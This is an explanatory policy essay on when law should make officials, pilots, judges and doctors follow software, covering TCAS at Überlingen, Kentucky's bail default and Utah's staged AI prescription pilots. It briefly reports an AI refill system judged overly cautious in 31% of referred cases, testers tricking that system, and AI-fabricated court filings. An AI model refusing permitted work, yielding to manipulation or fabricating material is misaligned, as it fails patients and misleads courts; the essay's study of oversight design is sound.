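In *Robophobia* (2022), Andrew Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, makes the best-known legal argument for following computers more often. He thinks people regularly choose a worse human over a better machine, and that laws and policies repeat the mistake. In his view, lawmakers should ask whether a system does a job better than the people who do it now, rather than whether it has flaws.

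Woods describes five forms of this bias. People expect better results from machines than from other people, and sometimes expect perfection. They demand more openness, wanting an explanation of an algorithm's decision when a judge may issue an order without giving reasons. They blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake. They trust machines less and lose that trust faster. They want a human involved even where that makes the results worse.

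Some of his evidence is strong. In one survey, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver for the same conduct, and awarded the victim more money. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost almost all faith in it, but they didn't react that way to a person's mistakes. Patients in other studies preferred a human provider even after researchers told them the machine was more effective.

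Woods's traffic examples are weaker. He cites Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance software on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for all American cars. But drivers use such software mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and they are supposed to supervise it constantly. Woods also treats Arizona's suspension of Uber's self-driving tests, after one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian there in 2018, as an overreaction. About a thousand people died in crashes with human drivers in the state that year, and the police had said that no driver could have avoided the pedestrian. But federal investigators later found that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that an attentive test driver would probably have had time to react.

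Woods distinguishes choices that affect only the chooser from choices that affect others. A patient who picks a warm but less accurate doctor mostly bears the consequences herself. When a caseworker ignores a more accurate program, the consequences fall on claimants, who have no say in the decision. The law therefore has more reason to make officials follow a computer than to make patients do so.

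He proposes four remedies. Lawmakers could switch the default, so that a machine does a job unless someone makes the case for a person. Designers could make software easier to accept, for example by giving users slight control over it. News reports about a self-driving car's crash could include the number of crashes that human drivers caused in the same period. Most radically, the law could keep people out of some decisions altogether.

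Designing algorithms to win people's trust needs care. Woods mentions a suggestion that algorithms pause before answering, as if thinking. An algorithm that did this in a benefits program might gain trust without making fewer mistakes.

### When distrust is sensible

Woods accepts that some distrust of computers is justified. A system can improve results overall but worsen them for a group that already fares badly. Its maker can also gain too much power over the people who depend on it. And people trust machines too much in some settings, so a campaign against robophobia could make automation bias worse.

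The way software fails also gives people good reason to distrust it. Its errors can be hard to see, as Horizon's were. They recur in every similar case, and nobody is accountable for the individual result. Woods replies that human explanations are often dishonest, and that a programmer can correct a machine much more easily than anyone can correct a judge. He is right about both, but a programmer can't correct an error until somebody notices it.

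Asking a machine to do better than people can also be ordinary caution about thin evidence rather than a phobia. American roads see a little more than one death for every 100 million miles driven. A new self-driving fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would still have about a three in ten chance of covering its first 100 million miles without a death, so a regulator has good reason to want a longer record before requiring people to use those cars.

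Woods would even accept some machines that are worse than people, if he had good reason to think they would soon be much better. But the people harmed in the meantime may not be the ones who benefit later. Woods himself cites the Tuskegee syphilis study as an example of researchers experimenting on vulnerable people. An agency that used a substandard program to stop housing benefits, in the hope of improving the program, would also be experimenting on people who couldn't refuse.

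### Two orders over Lake Constance

Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two planes with TCAS get dangerously close, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

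A controller in Zurich was handling the airspace alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had turned off his visual collision warning and the direct phone lines to neighboring centers, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him. He was busy at another screen with a late arrival.

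Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's pilots to descend. The Boeing's pilots started down about two seconds after that. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller repeated his order and told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was on their right, when it was on their left. He then missed the Boeing crew's report that they were following TCAS, because another pilot was talking at the same time. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

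Simulations by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organization, showed that the planes would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

| What the Tupolev follows | What the Boeing follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS (climbs) | TCAS (descends) | Safe |
| Controller (descends) | Controller (stays level) | No collision |
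| Controller (descends) | TCAS (descends) | Collision |
| TCAS (climbs) | Controller (stays level) | Probably no collision |

In the last row, a Tupolev that began climbing within five seconds at the 1,500 feet per minute TCAS requires would have been more than 700 feet above the Boeing when their paths crossed. But that combination is safe only because the controller happened to call the Tupolev. If he had ordered the Boeing to climb instead, both planes would have climbed.

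The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the American aviation regulator's review of the accident, reports that each crew followed its airline's training. The Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's crew had learned to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. International rules didn't settle which to follow, because one passage warned pilots not to maneuver against a TCAS instruction and another let them use their "best judgement".

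Aviation had already had a warning in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines 747 followed a controller's mistaken order to descend although its TCAS called for a climb. The other plane, a DC-10, was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. The 747's pilots dived underneath it at the last moment, and nine people on board were seriously injured. Japanese investigators did not send recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets flight rules, until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

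ICAO adopted clearer rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. Its procedures now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots may not maneuver in the direction opposite to the instruction. A controller who learns that a pilot is following TCAS must not try to change the plane's path until the conflict is over.

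A rule that pilots always obey the controller would also have saved both planes that night, so the need for coordination doesn't explain why ICAO chose the computer. The better explanation is that TCAS gives instructions only when normal air traffic control has already failed to keep planes apart. A rule favoring the controller would rely on the person who had just let the planes get too close. TCAS also reaches both crews almost at once, while a controller has to speak to each in turn. And the BFU thought pilots have no better basis for the decision than TCAS.

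Woods suggests that where people and machines work badly together, the law may have to choose an all-human or an all-machine system. Aviation instead combines the two. Pilots still fly the maneuver and can refuse it in an emergency, but they no longer choose between two conflicting orders.

A duty to obey makes any fault in the system more serious. Before the accident, engineers had already developed a change that would have reversed the Boeing's instruction to a climb once the Tupolev kept descending. According to the BFU, the planes would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed that instruction. A version of TCAS that handled reversals better came out only in 2008. A law that compels people to follow a computer should also set a deadline for fixing the computer's known faults.

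### Kentucky's default

Kentucky's 2011 bail law resembles the switched default that Woods recommends. It required judges to consider a risk score and made release without upfront payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the default if she found the defendant dangerous or likely to flee. She had to give a reason, but a few words were enough.

The law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases in a 2018 study. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

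She found that only slightly more people got out of jail, because many of those who no longer had to post bail would have paid it anyway. If 13 more defendants in every 100 avoid bail, but nine of them could have raised the money, only four more people go home. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased.

The economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the risk predictions that judges saw stayed the same but the recommendations changed. The new recommendations affected judges' decisions, so the recommendation to release people had an effect apart from the score.

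Whether a moderate risk justifies demanding bail is a policy question, and Kentucky's legislature had answered it. A judge who demanded money from a moderate-risk defendant may have agreed with the computer's forecast but rejected the legislature's policy. Judges have much less right to reject that policy than to question the forecast.

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames the politics of how judges get and keep their jobs. Kentucky elects its judges, so voters can blame a judge if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when she jails someone who would have been harmless. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) adds that a score that misrepresents risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use it, which gives judges another reason to avoid relying on scores. Pilots have much better incentives because a crash would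 endanger them too.

*Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, also departed from their pretrial staff's release recommendations, as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash-bail system violated due process because it let judges make decisions that were arbitrary in practice. Leaving everything to a human judge therefore does not guarantee fair procedure.

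Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude from Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Judges will probably follow a default less over time if they can override it with a few words. Kentucky could have published how often each judge departed from its default, or had a higher court review departures within a day or two. Before making the default stricter, though, the state should have checked a sample of departures to see whether the judges had good reasons.

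### Liability for ignoring a better system

Courts can also push people to follow a computer by holding them negligent when they don't. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable changes with technology. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs lacked such radios at the time, but the court didn't accept that as an excuse.

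Doctors get more protection, because courts usually compare them with other doctors. A doctor who doesn't use an AI diagnostic tool is fairly safe from liability until most of her colleagues use one, and American courts don't seem to have held a doctor negligent merely for not using AI. But courts sometimes require more than the profession does. In 1974 Washington State's supreme court held eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although eye doctors didn't routinely test people under 40.

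In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predict that malpractice law will eventually require machine diagnosis if it becomes clearly better than doctors' own. They worry that hospitals might then stop paying for a human opinion, that doctors would lose the skill to notice a machine's mistakes, and that later systems would have few new human diagnoses to learn from. They propose changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

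Ryan Abbott is less worried about replacing people. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he argues that if a maker shows its computer is safer than a person, courts should judge the computer's accidents by the negligence standard instead of the stricter rules for defective products. Once computers are generally safer, he would judge people against a "reasonable computer". A human driver would then have to pay for hitting a child whom a self-driving car would have avoided, even if no human could have braked in time. That would be unfair as a judgment of the driver's character, but it makes more sense as a way of deciding who pays, because it charges people for the extra danger of driving themselves.

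A doctor who overrides a system may face greater legal risk than one who never used it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality that a radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too.

Liability rules could lead doctors to follow software even when their own judgment is better. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a generally reliable program about 100 patients, and she is right about 60 of them. If she overrides it every time, 40 patients get the wrong treatment and have a strong case against her. If she always follows it, 60 get the wrong treatment, but each has a weaker case, so fear of lawsuits would push her toward the worse result. Courts could reduce that pressure by asking whether she had information the software lacked, such as an allergy missing from the file.

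Recent American law has dealt more with people who follow software too readily than with people who ignore it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth go ahead. The plaintiffs allege that the company used a program to cut off nursing care that doctors had recommended, and pressured employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. The surviving claims rest on the insurer's promise that medical staff would make such decisions. A California law in force since January 2025 lets only a doctor or another qualified professional refuse care as medically unnecessary.

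Lawsuits like these would seldom succeed against a benefits caseworker, because officials usually have broad immunity. A legislature that wants her to follow the software has to pass a law, as Kentucky did for its judges.

### Should a caseworker have to obey?

Collision avoidance is unusually well suited to a rule that people must follow the computer. Engineers tested TCAS at the task it performs. Pilots have no time to investigate, they learn within a minute whether the maneuver worked, and two crews have to act together. The rule also doesn't take away anyone's chance to argue their case. A decision to stop Ana Ruiz's housing payments differs in almost all of these respects.

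The agency's program may well match names to payroll records better than a caseworker does, but the caseworker has to decide whether Ruiz earned the money. So good overall test results for the matching aren't enough reason to make caseworkers follow the program, especially when a claimant shares a name with someone else. A law could reasonably make caseworkers accept a match of name, birth date and Social Security number if tests showed hardly any errors in such matches, as long as a claimant could still show that someone else had used her identity.

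How urgent a decision is depends on whether it would start or stop payments. If the agency takes two weeks to call the employer before it stops Ruiz's payments, it risks at most two weeks of benefits. An applicant who is about to lose her apartment can't wait that long. This supports requiring caseworkers to follow the program when it finds someone eligible, but not when it finds a reason to stop paying.

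The agency may never learn that it was wrong about Ruiz, because many people don't appeal. It could find such errors by investigating a random sample of matches every month. The duty to follow the program could then lapse automatically if the sample contained too many errors.

Coordination matters little in her case. Two caseworkers who treat similar claimants differently are being unfair, but neither makes the other's decision dangerous. Coordination matters more when an agency hands out a limited number of apartments, because two offices with different rankings might promise the same apartment to two families. Everyone then has to follow one list, though a person could draw it up instead of a computer.

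The right to be heard is the hardest condition to meet. If the law required the caseworker and the hearing judge to accept the match, Ruiz's hearing would be pointless because her notebook could not change the outcome. Even a driver caught by a type-approved speed camera may offer evidence that the camera was wrong. Kentucky's default avoided this problem because it pushed judges only toward release. A defendant with a low score had no reason to object, and one with a high score could still ask the judge to release him.

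A housing agency could copy that design. Caseworkers would have to pay a claimant whom the program found eligible, unless they had specific evidence against her and wrote it down. If the program found a reason to stop her payments, caseworkers would have to hear from her before deciding, and they could decide either way. To keep the default from weakening over time, as Kentucky's did, a supervisor would check a sample of the written reasons every month.

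## How could the rules change as computers improve?

When a legislature requires caseworkers to follow a program, or forbids them to, it bases that rule on the software available at the time. In five years the software may be much better, or a bad update may have made it worse. Lawmakers therefore need a way to give software more authority as the evidence builds up, and a way to take it back. Since January 2026, Utah has been trying one for prescriptions, which state law normally allows only licensed people to write, much as it allows only judges to decide court cases.

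### Acne treatment in three stages

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment without a doctor's visit. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. If a patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne, the AI must refuse to treat them or refer them to a person.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which supervision of the AI loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

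The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat stricter terms for such pilots. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. Before a pilot can move to the second stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and must not have missed any "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A critical failure at any stage sends every prescription back to physicians immediately.

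### What a sample can find

Suppose the AI gets 1% of its prescriptions wrong. It would still get 100 in a row right about 37% of the time (0.99^100), so a first stage of 100 prescriptions without an error is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Getting 500 in a row right would be much better evidence, because an AI with a 1% error rate would do that less than 1% of the time. But if the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, it will still get through 500 without one about 61% of the time.

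These figures hold only if the physician recognizes every error she sees. If she catches only 60% of them, she has about a 55% chance of finding no errors in 100 cases.

The monthly sample is better at detecting a steady problem. If the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and gets 20 wrong, a 10% sample will miss all 20 only about 12% of the time, so the state should learn of the problem within a month or two. On average, though, the sample will include only two of the 20 patients. The other 18 will keep using the wrong cream unless someone searches for them.

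Sampling is least likely to reveal errors that affect a small group. Suppose three of the first 300 patients are pregnant, and the AI misses one pregnancy in five. There is still about a 50% chance that it will catch all three and appear to have a perfect record. Utah partly deals with this by having independent auditors stress-test the safeguards. They can test the AI on 300 invented pregnant patients in an afternoon, without risk to anyone.

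A housing agency that copied Utah's stages would have the same difficulty with claimants like Ana Ruiz. If 2% of the people whose payments its program stops share a name with someone else, the first 100 cases would include only about two such people.

### What Utah has learned so far

Nolla's pilot is too new to have published results, but Utah has an older one. Since January, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, at $4 per renewal. Its founders said before the launch that the system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

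The results from the first five months were less impressive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Counting renewals that either physician approved, the agreement rate was 97%. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a person, and the physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of these.

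Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using information the AI had gathered. If the AI forgot to ask about a new symptom, the physician might well have agreed with it, and the case would have counted as a success. The American College of Physicians was right to object that agreement rates don't by themselves show the system is safe to use alone.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

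Utah has been slow to loosen its supervision. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made. The state refused to suspend the pilot but set up a joint working group with the board. It also tightened the test for moving to the second stage, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of drugs. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a blog post citing data from the radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received through September. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal in November. The pilot has therefore produced no evidence about how the AI performs without that check.

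On November 24 Utah's AI office posted a draft law that would prevent companies from describing the later stages as human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarizes it. Review would be "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluated the particular output for the patient before it reached her, and had the authority to reject it. Checking a sample would not count, nor would review by a clinician who had too many cases to judge properly. Systems that act without such review could operate only under temporary agreements with the state. Benefits agencies could adopt the same definition, which would stop them from claiming that a caseworker reviewed 2,000 decisions when she had looked at 40.

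### Ways to hand over authority and take it back

Staged review is one of several instruments that a government could use, and most of the others already exist somewhere.

| Instrument | Real example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Doctronic's first stage, in which physicians check every AI recommendation | The physicians rely on information the AI gathered |
| Opt-in use | The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | People who opt in may have simpler disputes |
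| Value limits | British Columbia's online tribunal, which hears small claims up to C$5,000 (people decide them) | A small sum can matter a great deal to a poor person |
| Expiry date | Utah's agreements, which last 12 months, with at most two extensions | Renewal can become routine |
| New approval after a model change | US rules on software in medical devices | The regulator must know about the change |
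| Return of decisions to people | Utah's automatic return to full physician review | Enough trained people must still be available |

Since 2022, American rules have let medical device manufacturers get a plan for future software changes approved in advance. They can then make the planned changes without a new application, though other significant changes still need one. This resembles Caputo's rule for material updates to agencies' software. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any amendment to the company's proposal. Whether switching to a new model requires an amendment depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old one.

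An expiry date is useful because it ends a program's use unless its supporters show that it deserves another year. Otherwise, a mediocre program stays in use until somebody finds the time and the votes to remove it.

The power to return decisions to people is worth little if too few trained people remain to make them. Suppose a benefits office needs 40 caseworkers to decide every claim by hand, and keeps eight after it automates. If it switches the software off for ten weeks, the eight will do two weeks' worth of work, leaving an eight-week backlog. An official who knows this will hesitate to switch off even a program she distrusts. The office could keep more staff than it normally needs, or borrow trained people from elsewhere, but either would use up some of the savings that justified the software.

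### How a hybrid system can freeze

Some of these instruments also help with a problem that law professor Rebecca Crootof described in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), soon after Wu predicted hybrid courts. She feared that such courts would make the law harder to change.

Judge-made law changes through many small decisions. One judge stretches a rule to fit an unusual case, others follow, and after twenty years the rule means something different. Judges also retire, and their replacements bring other experiences and ideas. Software keeps applying the reading its programmers gave it, or the pattern it learned from its training data, until somebody changes it. Changing it costs money, and by then the agency has built its procedures around the program and the vendor has a contract to protect.

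People may also forget that someone chose how to automate a rule. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 500 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5 for the same driving. Drivers would probably come to think of whichever version their city installed as simply the speed limit.

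Crootof argues that a person in the loop may not correct outdated results, because hybrid systems leave human discretion for exceptional cases, and a change in social attitudes can make the unfair result an ordinary one. Suppose a benefits program treats anyone who stays over three nights a week as a member of the claimant's household. When few couples lived that way, a caseworker could override the program in the rare unfair case. If 30% of claimants now have such a partner, she can't override it for all of them without appearing to defy the rule.

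Language models weaken part of this argument. An agency can give a model the text of a new statute or judgment, and the model can start applying it the same day. But models also create the opposite risk, that a vendor's update will change the rule without anyone noticing.

The institutional part of Crootof's argument is more convincing. The Post Office was still running a version of Horizon in 2025, six years after the High Court found the original unreliable, because replacing it had proved difficult.

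To prevent a freeze, Crootof suggests mandatory updates and planned obsolescence, with money set aside for both. She also mentions Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years. Replacement won't help if the new program learns from the old one's decisions, so its developers would need fresh rulings by people. Courts also need a way to get a program corrected when they reject its reading of a rule. The law could give an agency 30 days after such a ruling to correct the program and identify everyone it had affected. Australia's welfare tribunal had no power to force such a correction to Robodebt.

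Crootof accepts that freezing a rule is sometimes desirable, as when a country puts a right in its constitution. The danger is that a vendor or the current legislature will freeze many lesser rules that nobody meant to protect.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Human review also gets worse if the reviewers forget how to do the work. The best recent evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the centers had AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop, but a decline that large within months is worrying.

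Crootof cites similar evidence about airline pilots, who became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots arrived. A judge who mostly approves drafts might stay good at running hearings but likewise become worse at noticing missing arguments. That is a guess, since the evidence comes from other professions.

The supply of precedent could shrink too. Trials had already become rarer without AI. The legal scholar Marc Galanter showed in 2004 that 11.5% of American federal civil cases ended in a trial in 1962, but only 1.8% did in 2002. The law kept developing because judges still made it by ruling on motions. But if software settled most small disputes before any judge saw them, there would be fewer rulings on motions as well as fewer trials, and the cases that did reach a judge would come mainly from parties who could afford to continue.

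A court could deal with much of this by sending a random 2% of cases to human judges, who would decide them without seeing the software's answer. In a court with 50,000 small claims a year, that would be 1,000 cases. At two hours each, they would take a little more than one judge's working year. Judges would stay in practice and publish new rulings, and the court could investigate every case in which a judge and the software disagreed. The parties might object to waiting longer than everyone else, so the court should hear these cases first.

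### What is the person there to do?

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof and the law professors Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. Pairing a person with a machine may combine their weaknesses rather than their strengths, as lawmakers assume it will. They recommend that the law first name the person's job, then give her what she needs to do it. They identify nine possible jobs, and a weekly sample would be of little use for several of them.

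| The person's job | What she needs | What a weekly sample lets her do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mistakes | Time, and facts the software lacks | Correct those in the sample |
| Take over when the system fails | Current skill and enough colleagues | Keep in practice a little |
| Justify the decision | Knowledge of the reasons for it | Explain only the cases she read |
| Protect the person's dignity | Time to listen | Almost nothing |
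| Answer for the result | Power to change it | Take the blame for cases she never saw |
| Slow the process down | Authority to pause it | Stop later decisions |

The person's other three jobs are to help users deal with the system, show the public that someone has done something about its risks, and keep people employed. The last two may be honest political aims, but a law that pursues them shouldn't count the person as a safeguard against error.

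In Utah's pilots, a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, including those that no physician has read. That gives the patient someone to sue, but it makes the physician what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Utah's draft law would spread the responsibility more sensibly by allowing malpractice claims against anyone who controls an autonomous system, including its developer, as if they were a health care provider.

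For Ruiz, the most useful job is finding facts, and adding a second signature to the same payroll record wouldn't uncover any. The agency would still have to test whether its caseworkers can do that job.

### Permanent human sign-off

The rules could plausibly require a person to approve every decision indefinitely, however good the software became. China and Canada have already moved in that direction by banning AI judges. Due process, the European right to an independent tribunal, and scandals such as Robodebt also strengthen the case for requiring human approval. The EU's human oversight duties for high-risk uses such as benefits are due to apply from December 2027. American states are also making rules quickly. Tanner reports that 22 had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026, though not all of these laws concern human approval.

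The number of cases is the main pressure against permanently requiring a person to sign off. More than 78,000 were waiting in the Crown Court in England and Wales in mid-2025, and more than three million in American immigration courts. AI also makes it much easier to file a claim. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material made up by AI. His list includes only filings in which someone caught a fabrication, so it shows that litigants use AI but not how many do.

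If AI-written claims double a court's caseload and the number of judges stays the same, each judge has half as much time for each case. The sign-off rule will probably survive in most courts through the 2030s, but with judges spending less time on each decision they sign, which would preserve the appearance of human judgment while removing much of its value.

### A person only on appeal

A second arrangement would let software make the first decision and bring in a person only if someone objected. Britain's 2025 data law already allows this for many decisions. It is attractive because people spend their time only on disputed cases, and the public may accept it more readily than software with no appeal. Abiri argues that people need a "credible second look" from an impartial reviewer, and that a successful challenge should correct the rule as well as the individual result.

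AI-written appeals could reduce the staff time saved by automating decisions. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims a year, 2% of claimants appeal, and a person spends five hours on each appeal, for a total of 10,000 hours. If a free chatbot can write a decent appeal in a minute, perhaps 20% will appeal, and the appeals would take 100,000 hours, or an hour for every original claim. Many of the new appeals would be good ones from people who used to give up, so it would be wrong to treat the increase merely as abuse. But an agency with that much extra work might charge a fee or let software screen the appeals, and then some claimants would never reach a person.

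This arrangement will probably spread first to fines, fees and routine benefits. It will last only if the software makes so few mistakes that most people who lose have no good reason to appeal, or if governments pay for more reviewers.

### The machine as the default

In the third arrangement, software would normally make the final decision in certain classes of case, and anyone who wanted a person to decide would need a special reason. Bavaria's December 2026 law goes part of the way by letting AI make discretionary decisions, though people can still sue. In medicine, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on three new pilots that could eventually operate without human review. Nonalgorithmic describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself.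 The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would go further by licensing AI as a type of health care provider. It would still require insurance and preserve patients' right to human review.

Cost is the strongest pressure toward this arrangement, because once most people accept the software's answer, a government will find it hard to justify paying staff who change very few results. The main obstacle is public trust, and one large failure could set the idea back for years. Regulators also haven't agreed on how good the software must be. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at an October conference whether an algorithm that detects sepsis had to be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate, and said nobody knew. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a call for common standards and a central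 authority before any AI gets a license to practice.

Machine decisions will probably become the default for small matters, such as parking penalties, where a clear rule settles the result and a refund can correct a mistake. They are much less likely to become the default for prison sentences and child custody within the next few decades, because many objections to a robot judge in such cases don't depend on its error rate.

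A government could also drift from the first arrangement to the third without voting on it. Reviewers would approve decisions faster each year until the agency replaced full review with a sample, and the sample would shrink when budgets were tight. Utah's practice of publishing each agreement makes such drift easier to notice. Every agency could also publish a list of its programs, with the number of decisions each made last year and how many of those a person examined before they took effect.
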